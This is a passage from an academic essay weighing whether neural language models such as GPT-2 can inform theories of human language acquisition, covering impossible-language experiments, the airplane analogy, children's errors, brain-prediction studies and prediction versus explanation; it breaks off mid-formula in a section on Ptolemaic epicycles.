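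This study, too, had only one run per condition, and Wang and Ma rule out any statistical inference from it. Their reversal result is the opposite of what Ziv and colleagues found for English, where GPT-2 learned the reversed version slightly better. Kallini and colleagues, with five runs, found a small disadvantage for reversal. Reversal is also among the least informative rules in these studies, because it keeps every phrase together, in mirror image, and mainly disturbs the relations between pronouns and the nouns that normally come before them.

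The second premise is therefore false as Chomsky and his co-authors stated it, because GPT-2 is markedly worse at learning some reversible languages than English. A weaker premise still holds: the languages GPT-2 finds difficult are not the same as those humans supposedly cannot acquire. GPT-2 learns several rules that supposedly no child could learn with little or no added difficulty. These findings come from small networks of a 2019 design, and Ziv and colleagues acknowledge that larger and newer models might behave differently.

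### Whether an unselective learner is uninformative

Piantadosi responded to "Anything goes" that no such model exists, since "any model will necessarily have certain tendencies and biases" (quoted in Chemla and Nefdt). Chemla and Nefdt agree, and add that a learner able to acquire any language with enough training can still find some languages harder than others. If a learner needed 10 million words for one language and 10 billion for another, it would learn only the first from the amount of speech heard in childhood.

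So a learner without hard limits could still explain why some languages don't occur. But the differences in learning would have to be large, and for the simple counting rules the measured differences are tiny. Ziv and colleagues mention that small differences could grow over many generations of speakers. That might explain why a kind of language is rare, but it would not be the generative explanation. As Hunter stresses, the generative claim is that no child would develop a counting language in the first place, not that such a language dies out because people learn it poorly.

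Chemla and Nefdt also argue that GPT-2's preference for English does not show that an unspecialised learner would have the same preference. Developers have tried many network designs and kept those that did best on language, a process Chemla and Nefdt compare to natural selection, so it is unsurprising that the surviving designs prefer real languages. They add that a model trained on English ends up accepting more than English. For example, researchers have found nonsense strings that get a model to name a country's capital more reliably than the English phrase "The capital city of", whereas children who learn English do not also learn a private code of this sort.

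Bowers and Mitchell argue that a model's success on impossible languages is more informative than its failure. Theorems on learning show that an algorithm that does well on one type of data must do badly on another, so a model's failure on some impossible languages is expected. Its success on others, they write, falsifies the claim that it is an adequate model of human language learning. They conclude that these successes and the data gap are what we should expect from learners without human-like innate biases.

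The argument is sound against the claim that networks learn as people do, because a network that can acquire a language people cannot must learn differently. But Futrell and Mahowald do not make that claim. They hold that a model whose biases partly suit language can be informative even if it can also learn impossible languages. They also cite Musso's participants as a reason to doubt that humans can learn only possible languages. This point is weaker than the others, because the scans gave some indication that the participants handled the impossible rules differently from possible ones.

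Bolhuis and colleagues go further than Bowers and Mitchell and conclude that the models are uninformative about how children acquire language. They write that children cannot acquire patterns based on linear order, while detecting such patterns is "the whole point about LLMs". They attribute the gaps that Kallini and colleagues found to the complexity of the altered languages rather than to grammar. They also hold that children's stages of development do not resemble the way models learn. On the last point, Chemla and Nefdt cite Linnea Evanson and colleagues (2023), who found considerable overlap. Evanson's models, like children, learned agreement in statements before agreement in questions.

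The argument's weak step is from "different" to "uninformative". If a network easily learns counting rules, then learning from text does not in itself exclude them. If human languages never use such rules, the cause must be something that people have and the network lacks, such as an inborn grammar, a limited memory or the need to speak and understand in real time. The result is therefore informative about people, and it even helps Chomsky's case by ruling out an alternative explanation. It is true, as in premise 3, that such a network cannot itself be the explanation.

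Kallini and Potts want to drop the pass-or-fail verdict and study the pattern of successes and failures. Their programme has four phases:

1. Collect clear examples of possible and impossible languages.
2. Train models on matched pairs of them.
3. Work out which biases produced the results, and state explicitly how each might correspond to something in human cognition.
4. Change the model's design, its training text or its objective so that it separates the two kinds better, and return to the second phase.

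Kallini and Potts give memory as an example. Many current models have, in effect, perfect recall of long stretches of text, and reducing it might strengthen their preference for local patterns. Yang and colleagues made an early test of a similar idea by temporarily limiting a network's memory, but its gains on the disputed rules of English were inconsistent. Kallini and Potts also see language learning as a matter of degree, in people as well as in models, so they would compare how much training each language takes without setting a point at which a model counts as having learned it.

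The programme takes both kinds of result as evidence, so it doesn't treat a small difference between two learning curves as a refutation of either side. But it runs a risk that Chemla and Nefdt describe in another context: once designers adjust a model until it matches the human pattern, the match no longer shows that the pattern arises naturally. Kallini and Potts hope eventually to use a successful model as evidence about whether languages of unknown status are possible. The model would first have to identify impossible languages that its designers had not used in building it, and researchers would have to establish which languages are impossible without relying on the model.

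## The airplane analogy and what artificial systems show about minds

A network could find the same languages easy and hard as children do and still work differently from a child's mind. Kodner and colleagues compare using language models to understand the mental structures behind language with using airplanes to understand how birds fly. Birds and jets both propel themselves through the air. Engineers know how to build a jet but not a bird, yet it doesn't follow that birds burn jet fuel.

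Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, describe two clocks that look identical from outside, although one is digital and the other runs on clockwork. Someone who has opened only the digital clock would be wrong to expect a chip in the other. In a public discussion of Piantadosi's paper, Rosa Cao of Stanford raised the similar case of two students who pass an exam, one by understanding the material and the other by cheating. Kodner and colleagues quote Douglas Hofstadter on Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Hofstadter thought that its success revealed nothing about how people play chess. Futrell and Mahowald sum up the sceptics' attitude as the view that neural networks matter to linguists about as much as submarine engineering matters to someone who studies fish.

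Such comparisons are much older than language models, and people have used them to make different points. David Marr, who studied vision, wrote in 1982 that nobody could understand bird flight by studying only feathers, because feathers and the shapes of wings make sense only once one understands aerodynamics. In 1984 the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote that the question of whether machines can think is about as relevant as the question of whether submarines can swim. In the 1990s Kenneth Ford and Patrick Hayes used the history of flight to argue that artificial intelligence should stop trying to imitate people. Kodner and colleagues instead use the analogy to discuss how to explain human language.

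### From the same behaviour to the same mechanism

Spelled out, the argument behind the analogy is:

1. Language models reproduce much of people's linguistic behaviour.
2. Different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour.
3. What scientists know about networks and people suggests that their mechanisms are quite different.
4. So the behaviour of the models is no reason to think that human minds work as they do.

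Philosophers call the second premise multiple realizability. *Are Language Models Models?* (Resnik, 2026) gives an example from programming. In the Fibonacci sequence (0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, ...), each number is the sum of the two before it. One program starts at the beginning and keeps adding, so it reaches the twentieth number after the initial zero, 6,765, in 19 additions. Another calls itself to find each of the two previous numbers, and each of those calls does the same until it reaches the start of the sequence. It gives the same answer after 21,891 calls in total. The two programs produce identical answers but differ measurably in running time.

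Guest and Martin examine how researchers who compare networks with brains reason from one to the other. They find a pattern that looks like a valid deduction:

- If a model correlates with human behaviour or brain activity, the model does what humans do.
- The model correlates with human behaviour or brain activity.
- So the model does what humans do.

The argument is valid, but the clocks show that its opening conditional is false. Researchers can defend the converse, that if a model does what humans do, it will correlate with human data. But concluding from this and a successful correlation that the model does what humans do is the fallacy of affirming the consequent.

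Guest and Martin also notice a double standard. Someone who believed the original conditional would have to take failures as seriously as successes. Yet when a network labels a slightly altered photograph of a panda as a gibbon, researchers usually look for a way to improve the network and rarely conclude that networks do not see as people do.

Under the corrected conditional, a model that does what humans do must match human data, so a model that fails to match the data does not do what humans do. Kodner and colleagues accept this inference for a particular model in a particular learning setting, but not for neural networks as a class.

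### How much a match shows

Rawski and Baumont argued that Piantadosi's argument affirms the consequent. Piantadosi (2024) illustrates the fallacy in his postscript by noting that swimming makes people wet, but someone who is wet may have been in the shower or out in the rain. He agrees that his argument is not a valid deduction, but adds that very little in science is. His example is that physicists believe in thermodynamics because it predicts how steam engines behave, and nobody accuses them of a fallacy. Bayesian Spectacles' *Is Polya's Fundamental Principle Fundamentally Flawed?* likewise treats affirming the consequent as an error in deduction, while noting that learning from experience is inductive.

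The appeal to induction does not settle the matter. Guest and Martin say explicitly that they do not recommend deductive rules for inductive problems, and they hold that probabilistic arguments also go wrong if they misstate how a model relates to what it models. The real question is how much support a match provides, and Bayes's rule gives the answer:

odds after the match = odds before × P(match | same mechanism) ÷ P(match | different mechanism).

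The likelihood ratio is the probability of a match if the network and people share the same mechanism, divided by its probability if they don't. Here "same mechanism" means that they work alike in the respect under study. If the ratio is 1, the match provides no support for a shared mechanism. For example, a clockwork clock and a clock that needs no winding both show a quarter past three at that time, so reading their dials repeatedly reveals nothing about what is inside. Leaving them alone for a month would distinguish them, because the clockwork clock would stop without winding.

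Suppose a researcher starts out 10% confident that a network and children share a mechanism. The probabilities below are invented to show how the rule works.

| Observation | Probability if the mechanism is the same | Probability if it is different | Confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network passes an easy grammar test | 95% | 90% | 10.5% |
| The network makes the same unusual errors as children | 60% | 3% | 69% |
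| The network does not make those errors | 40% | 97% | 4.4% |

Passing the easy test barely raises the researcher's confidence, because a network with a different mechanism would probably pass it too. Even ten independent tests of this kind would raise it to only 16%. The unusual errors are far more informative, just as two students' identical strange wrong answers are better evidence of copying than identical right ones.

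By this standard, Piantadosi is right that a match can be evidence, and Rawski and Baumont are right that fluent English is weak evidence of mechanism. The steam engine supports thermodynamics because rival theories predicted something else. Piantadosi himself praises physicists for testing their theories against nearly every alternative anyone can think of. But we would expect fluent models both if people learn as networks do and if people have an inborn grammar and networks make up for the lack of one with vast amounts of text.

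Kodner and colleagues go too far in the other direction when they say that a positive result can support a model only if there are outside reasons to find the model plausible. Those reasons determine how probable the model is before the result, but a sufficiently distinctive match could overcome a low starting probability, as in the second row of the table.

### What aircraft taught about birds

The history of flight offers a test of the analogy, since scientists now understand both birds and planes well. At first, aircraft designers learned from birds. The German glider pioneer Otto Lilienthal measured the lift of curved wings and published *Birdflight as the Basis of Aviation* in 1889. The Wright brothers watched soaring birds twist their wingtips to keep their balance, and built aircraft with wings that twisted.

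Later the lessons went the other way. In steady flight, the lift on a wing is

L = ½ρv²SC,

where ρ is the density of the air, v the speed, S the area of the wing and C a number that depends on the wing's shape and its angle to the air. To stay up, a flyer needs lift equal to its weight. Taking C as 1, a one-tonne light aircraft with 16 square metres of wing must fly at about 32 metres per second, and a nine-kilogram albatross with 0.6 square metres must fly at about 16. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the wing is made of metal or feathers.

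Engineers also worked out that producing lift causes drag, and that at a given weight and speed this drag falls with the square of the wingspan. That helps explain why albatrosses and gliders have long, narrow wings. In the 1960s the biologist Colin Pennycuick, who was also a pilot, adapted helicopter theory to estimate how much power a pigeon needs at different speeds.

Aircraft taught biologists much less about how a bird produces that power. A jet has engines for thrust and wings for lift, while a bird's wings supply both. No study of jet engines would reveal how flight muscles contract, how the brain coordinates a wingbeat or how a chick learns to fly. Aircraft theory could even mislead. In 1934 the French zoologist Antoine Magnan reported a calculation that treated insects' wings like the fixed wings of a plane and implied that insects should not be able to fly. In the 1990s Charles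 Ellington and colleagues at Cambridge studied live hawkmoths and a large mechanical model that flapped its wings, and traced much of the missing lift to a swirl of air along the front edge of the flapping wing.

So the airplane analogy is poor support for the claim that we can learn nothing about natural systems from artificial ones. Lessons about lift carried over from planes to birds because both face the same physical problem, and biologists could check the predictions on birds. But those lessons also depended on a theory of how planes fly, and someone who had an airliner but no such theory would have learned very little about birds from it.

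### Marr's three levels

Marr distinguished three levels of explanation for systems that process information. Flight fits them only loosely, because a wing does not compute anything, but the comparison shows which lessons transferred.

| Level | What it explains | In flight | In language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computational | The problem the system solves, and why the solution works | How lift balances weight | What a speaker or learner has to work out, and from what information |
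| Algorithmic | The steps and representations it uses | The sequence of movements in a wingbeat | How a listener builds up a sentence's structure word by word |
| Implementational | The physical machinery | Muscle and feathers, or engines and metal | Neurons, or computer chips |

Aircraft were most informative at the computational level and least at the implementational level. The dispute about language is mainly over whether a network's algorithm resembles the mind's, and nobody in the exchange thinks that a computer chip resembles a neuron.

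Futrell and Mahowald think there is reason to expect some resemblance between language models and human minds. They appeal to the contravariance principle, which holds that harder problems have fewer solutions, so different systems that solve the same hard problem are likely to converge on similar mechanisms. Resnik doubts that this applies to language, because he thinks language consists of several very different problems rather than one hard one. He also points out that nature does not always converge. Sharks and dolphins both have to catch prey, but sharks sense electric fields and dolphins rely on echoes. He adds that medical researchers choose model animals for mechanisms they have already established resemble ours, studying influenza in ferrets because of their lungs and tumours in mice because of their cancer genes.

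Resnik then imagines two aliens who evolved separately from us over billions of years. Within a year of landing, they have read nearly everything ever written and become superb conversationalists, and they let scientists probe their brains. He sees no reason to expect their mechanisms to correspond to ours. He uses the term "argument from amazingness" for the tempting inference that a system must work in a human way because it does something so human so well.

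Futrell and Mahowald accept the comparison and reply that it would be negligent not to study the aliens. If sharks with easily probed brains landed among dolphin scientists, the scientists would learn a great deal. They would have to ask what catching prey requires and whether a more abstract description fits both animals. Futrell and Mahowald also reject dividing language into separate problems, citing evidence that people process sound, syntax and meaning together.

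Their reply rebuts the idea that an alien mechanism would be uninformative, but it doesn't answer Resnik's question of why anyone should expect that mechanism to match ours. Scientists who assumed that dolphins hunt like sharks would have been mostly wrong, though in 2011 biologists reported that the Guiana dolphin can detect weak electric fields, as sharks can, using pits on its snout. Studying sharks might have suggested this hypothesis, but only experiments on the dolphin could confirm it.

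The principle also assumes that both systems are solving the same problem. The commentary *A promise of LLMs* objects that learning from 30 trillion words is so different from learning from about 100 million that convergence is in doubt.

### Backpropagation and memory

Kodner and colleagues list three known differences between networks and people, including the data gap and backpropagation. Backpropagation works out how each parameter contributed to an error by sending the error backwards through the network, layer by layer, using the same connection strengths that carried the signal forwards. Neuroscientists generally consider this implausible in a brain, where signals travel along a nerve fibre in one direction. Kodner and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have designed alternatives that neurons could carry out more plausibly.

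The objection applies only to learning, because the finished network does not need backpropagation to process a sentence. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (Suzuki and Sugawara, 2026) describes a precedent in vision research, where the layers of networks trained to recognise objects can predict activity in successive stages of the primate visual system. Engineers normally train such networks with backpropagation, so an implausible way of learning can still lead to representations like the brain's.

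The remaining difference is memory. GPT-3 could use about 2,000 tokens of preceding text, each exactly as written, and by 2025 several commercial models could use a million. People forget the exact wording of a sentence soon after understanding it. This difference matters for any claim that a network reads as people do. But Futrell and Mahowald cite Soo Hyun Ryu and Richard Lewis (2025), who found that the way transformers use earlier words resembles existing models of human working memory. A network may therefore retrieve earlier words in a somewhat human way, even though it stores far more of them than a person does.

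### Children's errors and the order of learning

Errors are better evidence than fluency, and linguists and neural network researchers have argued about one type of error for forty years. Children learning English say *feeled* for *felt*, applying the regular past tense to an irregular verb. Kodner and colleagues put such over-regular forms at 5% to 10% of what children produce in English, German and Spanish. The opposite mistake, such as *wang* for *winged* on the model of *sang*, accounts for under 1% of German participles, 0.2% of English forms and 0.01% of Spanish ones. Many children use *felt* correctly at first, start saying *feeled* once they discover the regular pattern, and later return to *felt*.

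Rumelhart and McClelland's 1986 network appeared to go through the same dip. But they had first trained it on ten common verbs, most of them irregular, and then added 410 more, most of them regular. Pinker and Prince argued in 1988 that this unnatural order had produced the dip. They also found that the network's errors depended on how common a pattern was, whereas Kodner and colleagues report that children over-apply a regular pattern whether or not it is common.

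Much better networks revived the debate. In 2018 Christo Kirov and Ryan Cotterell argued that modern designs answered most of Pinker and Prince's criticisms. Maria Corkery and colleagues (2019), Kate McCurdy and colleagues (2020), and Kodner and other colleagues (2022 and 2023) found that the errors still differed from people's. The networks remained too sensitive to frequency, did not show the dip where they should, and did not make over-regular errors much more often than over-irregular ones. Kodner and colleagues suggest that the problem lies in neural networks as a class, but allow that a future design might solve it.

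These studies used small networks built to inflect words. In 2025, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues published a study of a language model, GPT-J. They gave it invented adjectives and compared its choice between the endings *-ness* and *-ity* with the choices of a rule-based and an analogy-based learner. Where usage varies, the analogy-based learner matched GPT-J much better. Even for regular patterns, GPT-J was sensitive to the frequency of individual words. The experiment did not test past tenses, and GPT-J dates from 2021, but the sensitivity to frequency persisted in a model trained on hundreds of billions of tokens.

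Today's chatbots almost never write *feeled*, but neither do adults. So to compare a large model with a child, researchers would have to test copies of the model saved at many points during training. Until someone finds the children's pattern in those copies without arranging the data to produce it, this evidence counts against a shared mechanism for learning inflection. Its strength depends on whether children really follow an all-or-nothing rule, which James McClelland and Karalyn Patterson disputed in 2002.

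The order in which children learn things is a further test. In *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition*, Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues (2023) describe recordings of six English-learning children between the ages of one and three. On average, two of them shared fewer than 20 of their first 100 words and about 40% of their first 1,000. Yet such children have much the same grammar before they turn three, with word order and the main inflections firmly in place. This suggests that grammar depends less than vocabulary on which words a child hears.

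Networks resemble children in some respects. Evanson and colleagues found, for example, that both master agreement in statements before agreement in questions. This is weak evidence, because agreement in questions is rarer and more complicated, so almost any learner would master it later. Comparing how they learn single words is more revealing. Tyler Chang and Benjamin Bergen reported in 2022 that frequency affects the order in which words are learned far more in language models than in children. Concreteness, which helps children learn a word, had a markedly different effect in the models. Futrell and Mahowald grant that the models' trajectory may not match the human one, but maintain that the models' success is still relevant to how language learning is possible.

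### Predicting reading times and brain activity

Piantadosi also relies on evidence that language models predict human data, including brain recordings. The simplest measure of this kind is surprisal, the penalty in bits that a model receives for a word in training. The less the model expected the word, the higher its surprisal. Across many languages and large datasets, people take longer to read words with higher surprisal.

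Nair and Phillips (2026), in *Across the Levels of Analysis*, warn that psychologists have been through something similar. In the 1960s many hoped that a sentence's difficulty would depend on the number of grammatical transformations needed to derive it. Some predictions held, but more cases contradicted the theory, which became a cautionary tale. Surprisal predicts difficulty far more accurately, but it too relates overall complexity to overall difficulty without describing the steps a reader goes through.

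Its failures are therefore informative. In *The horse raced past the barn fell*, readers take *raced* to be the main verb and have to start again when they reach *fell*. Surprisal predicts some difficulty there, but Kuan-Jung Huang and colleagues (2024) found that it systematically predicts too little. Nair and Phillips also cite studies in which model probabilities did not reproduce how people respond when two participants in an event swap roles. Nor did the probabilities explain certain brain responses to words, because the models confuse words that are merely related to the context with words that fit it. Human reading seems to involve more than prediction from context.

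Predicting brain activity is more ambitious. Researchers record people's brain activity while they read or hear sentences, along with a network's internal vectors for the same sentences. They then fit a formula that predicts the brain activity from the vectors and test it on other sentences. Suzuki and Sugawara report that Martin Schrimpf and colleagues (2021) did this with data from brain scans and from electrodes on the brain's surface. Transformers predicted a substantial share of the variation that a model could possibly explain. Even untrained transformers predicted some of it, and some researchers took this to suggest that the architecture itself captures something about the brain.

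Ebrahim Feghhi and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the same scans and attributed much of this success to simple properties such as sentence length and word position. Information about syntax in context added little. If they are right, the untrained networks' success is weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio close to 1, because any system that keeps track of position would share it.

Models with rival mechanisms can also fit such data well. Nair and Phillips cite a 2026 model based on predictive coding, the idea that each level of the brain predicts the activity of the level below and receives back only the errors. The model accounted for reading data about as well as language models of similar size, and its components correspond to proposed steps in human processing.

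Suzuki and Sugawara add that language lacks the map of processing stages that made the comparison convincing for vision. Scientists know the order of the main stages in visual processing, so they could check that a network's early layers corresponded to the early stages. But when Pascale Tremblay and Anthony Dick surveyed neuroscientists in 2016, they found no agreed definition even of Broca's and Wernicke's areas, the two best-known language regions. Without agreed stages, there is no accepted way to tell whether a good prediction reflects a shared mechanism or only a shared correlate.

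### What an existence proof can establish

A system that works differently from people can still show that something is possible. Aircraft show that sustained level flight doesn't require flapping, even though birds flap. Warstadt and Bowman (2022), in *What Artificial Neural Networks Can Tell Us About Human Language Acquisition*, apply this reasoning to claims about what a child needs in order to learn a grammar. Their method is to remove the supposed requirement and see whether a network learns the grammar anyway.

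For example, someone might claim that learners have to hear clauses embedded three deep before they can judge them, as in *I think you know that John told the lawyer where the girl lives*. A researcher could test this by deleting all such sentences from the training text and checking whether the network still prefers *lives* to *live*. If it does, the result applies to children as long as the network had no relevant advantage over them. Any disadvantage, such as never having seen a girl or a lawyer, makes the success more convincing.

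A network's failure to learn something is evidence about children only if the network had every advantage they have. Warstadt and Bowman list several of these advantages: sight and other senses, interaction with other people, the ability to act on surroundings, and intonation. Networks typically have other advantages, including a larger, more exact working memory and much more text, written and punctuated by careful adults. Researchers can easily reduce the amount of text, but they can't easily give a network a child's experiences. Warstadt and Bowman conclude that successes are more informative than failures. They also grant that children may have a bias that isn't necessary for learning.

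Kodner and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion, that failures are more informative, for two reasons. The practical reason is that a model may pass a test by using a shortcut. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues found further evidence of this when they trained two 5-gram models, one on words and one on parts of speech, with the same child-language text as a small transformer called BabyBERTa. At least one of the two beat the transformer on 11 of the 23 sets in Zorro. Neither represents sentence structure, so success on any of those 11 sets doesn't show that a model has learned grammar. Across all the sets, the transformer averaged 79% and the word-based model 63%.

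The other reason is multiple realizability. People and networks may solve the same problem in different ways, so a network's success does not show that people use the same method. This objection does not count against Warstadt and Bowman, because they do not claim that people do. A network that learns a rule without an inborn principle refutes the claim that learners need one, whatever mechanism the network uses. Multiple realizability even supports this argument, because the more ways there are to solve a problem, the less likely it is that any one ingredient is indispensable.

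Suzuki and Sugawara make the same distinction with terms from the philosophy of science. A how-possibly explanation shows how something could come about, and a how-actually explanation identifies the mechanism that does bring it about. Models that aim only at the first kind are called modal models, since they are about what is possible or necessary. One of their examples is the economist Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation. Two kinds of pieces stand on a grid, and a piece moves if too few of its neighbours, say fewer than a third, are of its own kind. Separate neighbourhoods form even though no piece needs a majority of its own kind to stay put. The model undermined the belief that segregation must result from strong prejudice, although it did not describe any real city.

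Suzuki and Sugawara hold that a language model can do the same for beliefs about grammar. They accuse both sides of all-or-nothing thinking. In their view, Kodner and colleagues dismiss the models because they do not explain how people actually learn, while Piantadosi treats a demonstration of what is possible as an account of what people do. The criticism fits Piantadosi better. In his postscript he argues that whatever principles allow the models to work are the most promising ones for linguistics, which does not follow from their success. Kodner and colleagues grant at the outset that models can offer existence proofs about procedures that may underlie a cognitive function.

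A modal model also has to be credible, meaning that informed people find its scenario plausible. For language, this leads back to the original disagreement, because someone who thinks that children need innate constraints will not find a learner trained on trillions of words a credible model of a child, however well it performs. Training on less text makes the scenario more credible, but networks trained on a child's amount of speech have not yet learned the rule for forming questions, so there is still no proof that a learner could acquire that rule without an inborn grammar.

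Suzuki and Sugawara place models on a continuum from how-possibly to how-actually explanations, and see the BabyLM Challenge as a step towards the latter. The challenge does make the models' training data more like what a child hears, but this doesn't necessarily bring them closer to explaining how children learn. A network trained on exactly what one child heard might still learn by a method no child uses, just as an aircraft could match an albatross in weight, wing and speed and still have a propeller.

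## What a theory must do to explain language

Even if a network learned English exactly as children do, its success alone would not show how children learn it. Kodner and colleagues therefore argue separately that language models cannot be scientific theories of language, because "prediction is not explanation". Piantadosi holds that the models are already theories, although nobody can yet interpret them.

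### Prediction, description and explanation

Piantadosi compares research on language models to early medicine, when people knew that lemons cured scurvy but not why. An explanation identifies what a result depends on, so it also applies to conditions that nobody has tried. Without one, the British navy replaced lemons with West Indian limes in the nineteenth century, assuming that the acid cured scurvy. Limes are just as sour but contain much less vitamin C, and in 1876 scurvy broke out on a British Arctic expedition that relied on lime juice.

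Chomsky made a related distinction in *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965). He called a grammar descriptively adequate if it correctly describes what a native speaker knows, including which sentences are well formed and how they are structured. He called a general theory of language explanatorily adequate if it selects the descriptively adequate grammar from the primary linguistic data. In the accordion example, a list of good and bad questions only records the facts, while the hierarchical rule describes what speakers know. An explanatorily adequate theory would also have to yield that rule, rather than the linear one, from the mostly simple questions that children hear.

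This is a narrow sense of explanation, tied to how children acquire a grammar. Philosophers of science have proposed more general accounts:

- **Laws.** Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed in 1948 that scientists explain an event by deducing it from a general law and the facts of the case. This admits too much. From the length of a flagpole's shadow and the angle of the sun, anyone can deduce the height of the pole, but the shadow does not explain the height.
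- **Mechanisms.** An explanation identifies the parts that produce a phenomenon, what they do and how they fit together. Suzuki and Sugawara, who adopt this account, mention the Hodgkin–Huxley equations. These describe accurately how the voltage across a nerve cell's membrane changes, but not how charged particles get through it.
- **Unification.** Michael Friedman and Philip Kitcher held that science explains by deriving many phenomena from a few patterns, as Newton did with falling objects, tides and the orbits of planets.

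Generative grammar does best on unification, because one constraint on gaps can cover questions, relative clauses and clefts in many languages. It does worst on mechanisms, because nobody knows how a brain would carry out its operations. A language model's prediction can be deduced from its parameters and the preceding text, but a deduction need not be an explanation. For example, the height of a flagpole can be deduced from the length of its shadow and the angle of the sun, but the shadow doesn't explain the height. The model does have parts that produce its behaviour, and researchers who trace them can explain the model. To explain people in the same way, they would have to show that those parts correspond to something in the brain.

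Suzuki and Sugawara use a relatively lenient version of this requirement. The model must take the same kind of input as people and show the same patterns of behaviour. Researchers must also be able to map it onto a brain using the kinds of transformation that map one person's brain onto another's. They conclude that current language models do not fully meet either condition.

### The criteria in the dispute

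Participants in the debate rarely commit to one account of explanation. Instead, they appeal to six criteria, on which the two approaches have very different strengths.

| Criterion | Language models | Generative grammar |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive success | Predict running text and most judgments on minimal pairs | Predicts contrasts between sentences and gaps in the range of human languages, but not running text |
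| Formal precision | Complete, since they run on a computer | High in some frameworks, often low in Minimalism |
| Ruling out what does not occur | Weak, since GPT-2 learned some counting rules almost as well as English | The central aim, though the formalisms alone do not achieve it |
| Intelligibility to people | Low for a trained model | High for single principles |
| Answering "why this and not that?" | Indirect, through experiments on designs and training text | Direct, though the principles themselves lack an agreed explanation |
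| Open, repeatable methods | Good for some models, poor for commercial ones | Anyone can check judgments with speakers, but few can run the grammar |

Piantadosi's best point against Minimalism is that it lacks formal precision. A theory that runs on a computer has to be complete enough to produce predictions, and its gaps soon show. Chesi (2025), in *A Conclusive Remark on Linguistic Theorizing and Language Modeling*, largely agrees, although he works in Minimalism himself. He thinks other generative frameworks, such as lexical functional grammar, are more precise, and he defends using ideas that are not yet precise. But he also accepts Sophie Hao's observation that vagueness can strengthen a reader's feeling of understanding and make a theory seem to explain more, so that feeling is a poor test of a theory.

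Generative grammar rightly aims to exclude rules that no human language uses, but it has only partly succeeded. Futrell and Mahowald point out that a language in which the verb agrees with the nearest noun is context-free, as is one in which speakers form questions by fronting the first *is*. Formal versions of Minimalism can generate every context-free language, so they need further assumptions to exclude these rules. Chesi defends networks on similar grounds. Some linguists deny that networks can be theories of language because they can in principle compute anything. Chesi replies that phrase-structure grammars with unrestricted rules can too, and that Chomsky's early work consisted largely of finding the right restrictions.

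Futrell and Mahowald also question generative linguistics' style of explanation, which they call, following Martin Haspelmath, "explanation by constrained description". Its appeal was that one set of restrictions would explain both how children learn and why languages resemble each other. Learners seemed to need hard restrictions anyway, so it was natural to attribute the resemblances to those restrictions. But neural networks can generalise well without them. Generative linguists can still maintain that children have such restrictions, but Futrell and Mahowald think the hypothesis has lost its elegance. Their assessment is fair, although the networks that generalise best were trained on far more language than any child hears.

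Chomsky's test of a theory is whether it answers "Why this and not that?", and Piantadosi thinks Chomsky's own theories do badly on it too. Chomsky attributes the properties of languages to genetics, simplicity or "perfection", but nobody has explained how a brain, let alone a genome, encodes a binding principle. Piantadosi prefers explanations from memory, communication and culture. For example, languages tend to keep related words close together, which reduces the load on memory. He adds that Newton's laws are deep science even though they do not explain why they hold.

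But generative linguists can cite Newton in their defence. If his law of gravitation can explain the tides when he could not explain gravity itself, a principle of grammar can explain a pattern in questions before anyone has traced the principle to a gene. The strength of that explanation then depends on how many unrelated facts the principle covers and whether a rival covers them better.

### Fitting the law of gravity

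Piantadosi uses gravity to argue that fitting parameters to data can amount to choosing between theories. He imagines a physicist who does not know whether gravity weakens in proportion to the distance *r* or to its square. The physicist writes one formula that contains both possibilities:

F(r, α) = α · (1/r) + (1 − α) · (1/r²).

The formula reduces to 1/r when α = 1 and to 1/r² when α = 0, so the value of α that best fits the measurements shows which theory is better.

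The planets provide suitable data. A planet on a nearly circular orbit accelerates towards the Sun in proportion to r/T², where r is its distance from the Sun and T is the time it takes to go round. If we measure r in units of the Earth's distance and T in years, this is 1 for the Earth. The 1/r and 1/r² theories both give 1 as well, so we need another planet to choose between them. Jupiter is 5.2 times as far from the Sun and takes 11.86 years, which gives 5.2/11.86² = 0.037. The 1/r theory predicts 1/5.2 = 0.192 and the 1/r² theory predicts 1/5.2² = 0.037, so the best value of α is 0.

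Piantadosi thinks that training a language model does the same thing on a vast scale. The network's parameters can express an enormous range of theories, and training searches for the one that makes the text most probable. The difference is that nobody writes the candidates into the network, so the winner is hard to recognise. To illustrate, he writes the gravity formula in a less helpful way:

F(r, α) = (α · (r − 1) + 1) / log((eʳ)ʳ).

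The function is the same because log((eʳ)ʳ) equals r², but a reader has to work out that α = 0 means the inverse-square law. A language model poses the same problem with billions of parameters. He writes that "the theory is certainly in there", even if it is hard to tell what is going on.

Kodner and colleagues reply that physics had already supplied both candidate formulas, which are short and which anyone can interpret. The fitting only chose between them, so it was a tool for testing theories and not a theory itself. The calculation for Jupiter also supports their argument, because turning the planet's 11.86-year period into a force requires Newton's laws of motion.

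The reply does not show that candidates must always come from an existing theory. Piantadosi cites several programs that infer laws from data. One of them, BACON, by Pat Langley and colleagues, used a table of distances and periods to rediscover Kepler's law that T² is proportional to r³. So a fitting procedure can produce a theory. But BACON's result was a short equation that anyone could apply to a moon or a satellite. Researchers get nothing comparable from a trained language model until they work out what its parameters do.

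Kodner and colleagues offer the three-body problem as a closer parallel. When two bodies attract each other, a formula gives their positions at any time. When a third joins them, Newton's laws still apply exactly, but there is no general formula, so a computer has to calculate the motion in small steps. In 2020 Philip Breen and colleagues very successfully trained a neural network to predict such motions. Kodner and colleagues write that, by Piantadosi's reasoning, the network should now be a serious rival to theoretical physics, which is absurd.

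The example refutes the idea that the best predictor is always the best theory. But Breen's network learned from motions that a computer had calculated with Newton's equations, so it approximated a theory that physicists already had. Linguists have no equations for calculating what people will say, however slowly. Where no complete theory exists, a good predictor might still be the best starting point for finding one.

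### Epicycles

Kodner and colleagues also compare language models to Ptolemy's second-century astronomy. In his Earth-centred system, a planet moves on a small circle, the epicycle, whose centre travels around a larger circle. By their account, astronomers kept adding epicycles within epicycles, and when Copernicus proposed his Sun-centred theory, the old system fitted the observations better. Copernicus was nevertheless closer to the truth, so fitting the data is not enough.

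The mathematics behind the comparison is sound. Stacking circles on circles amounts to adding terms of the form

z(t) = Σ cₖ · eⁱᵏᵗ,

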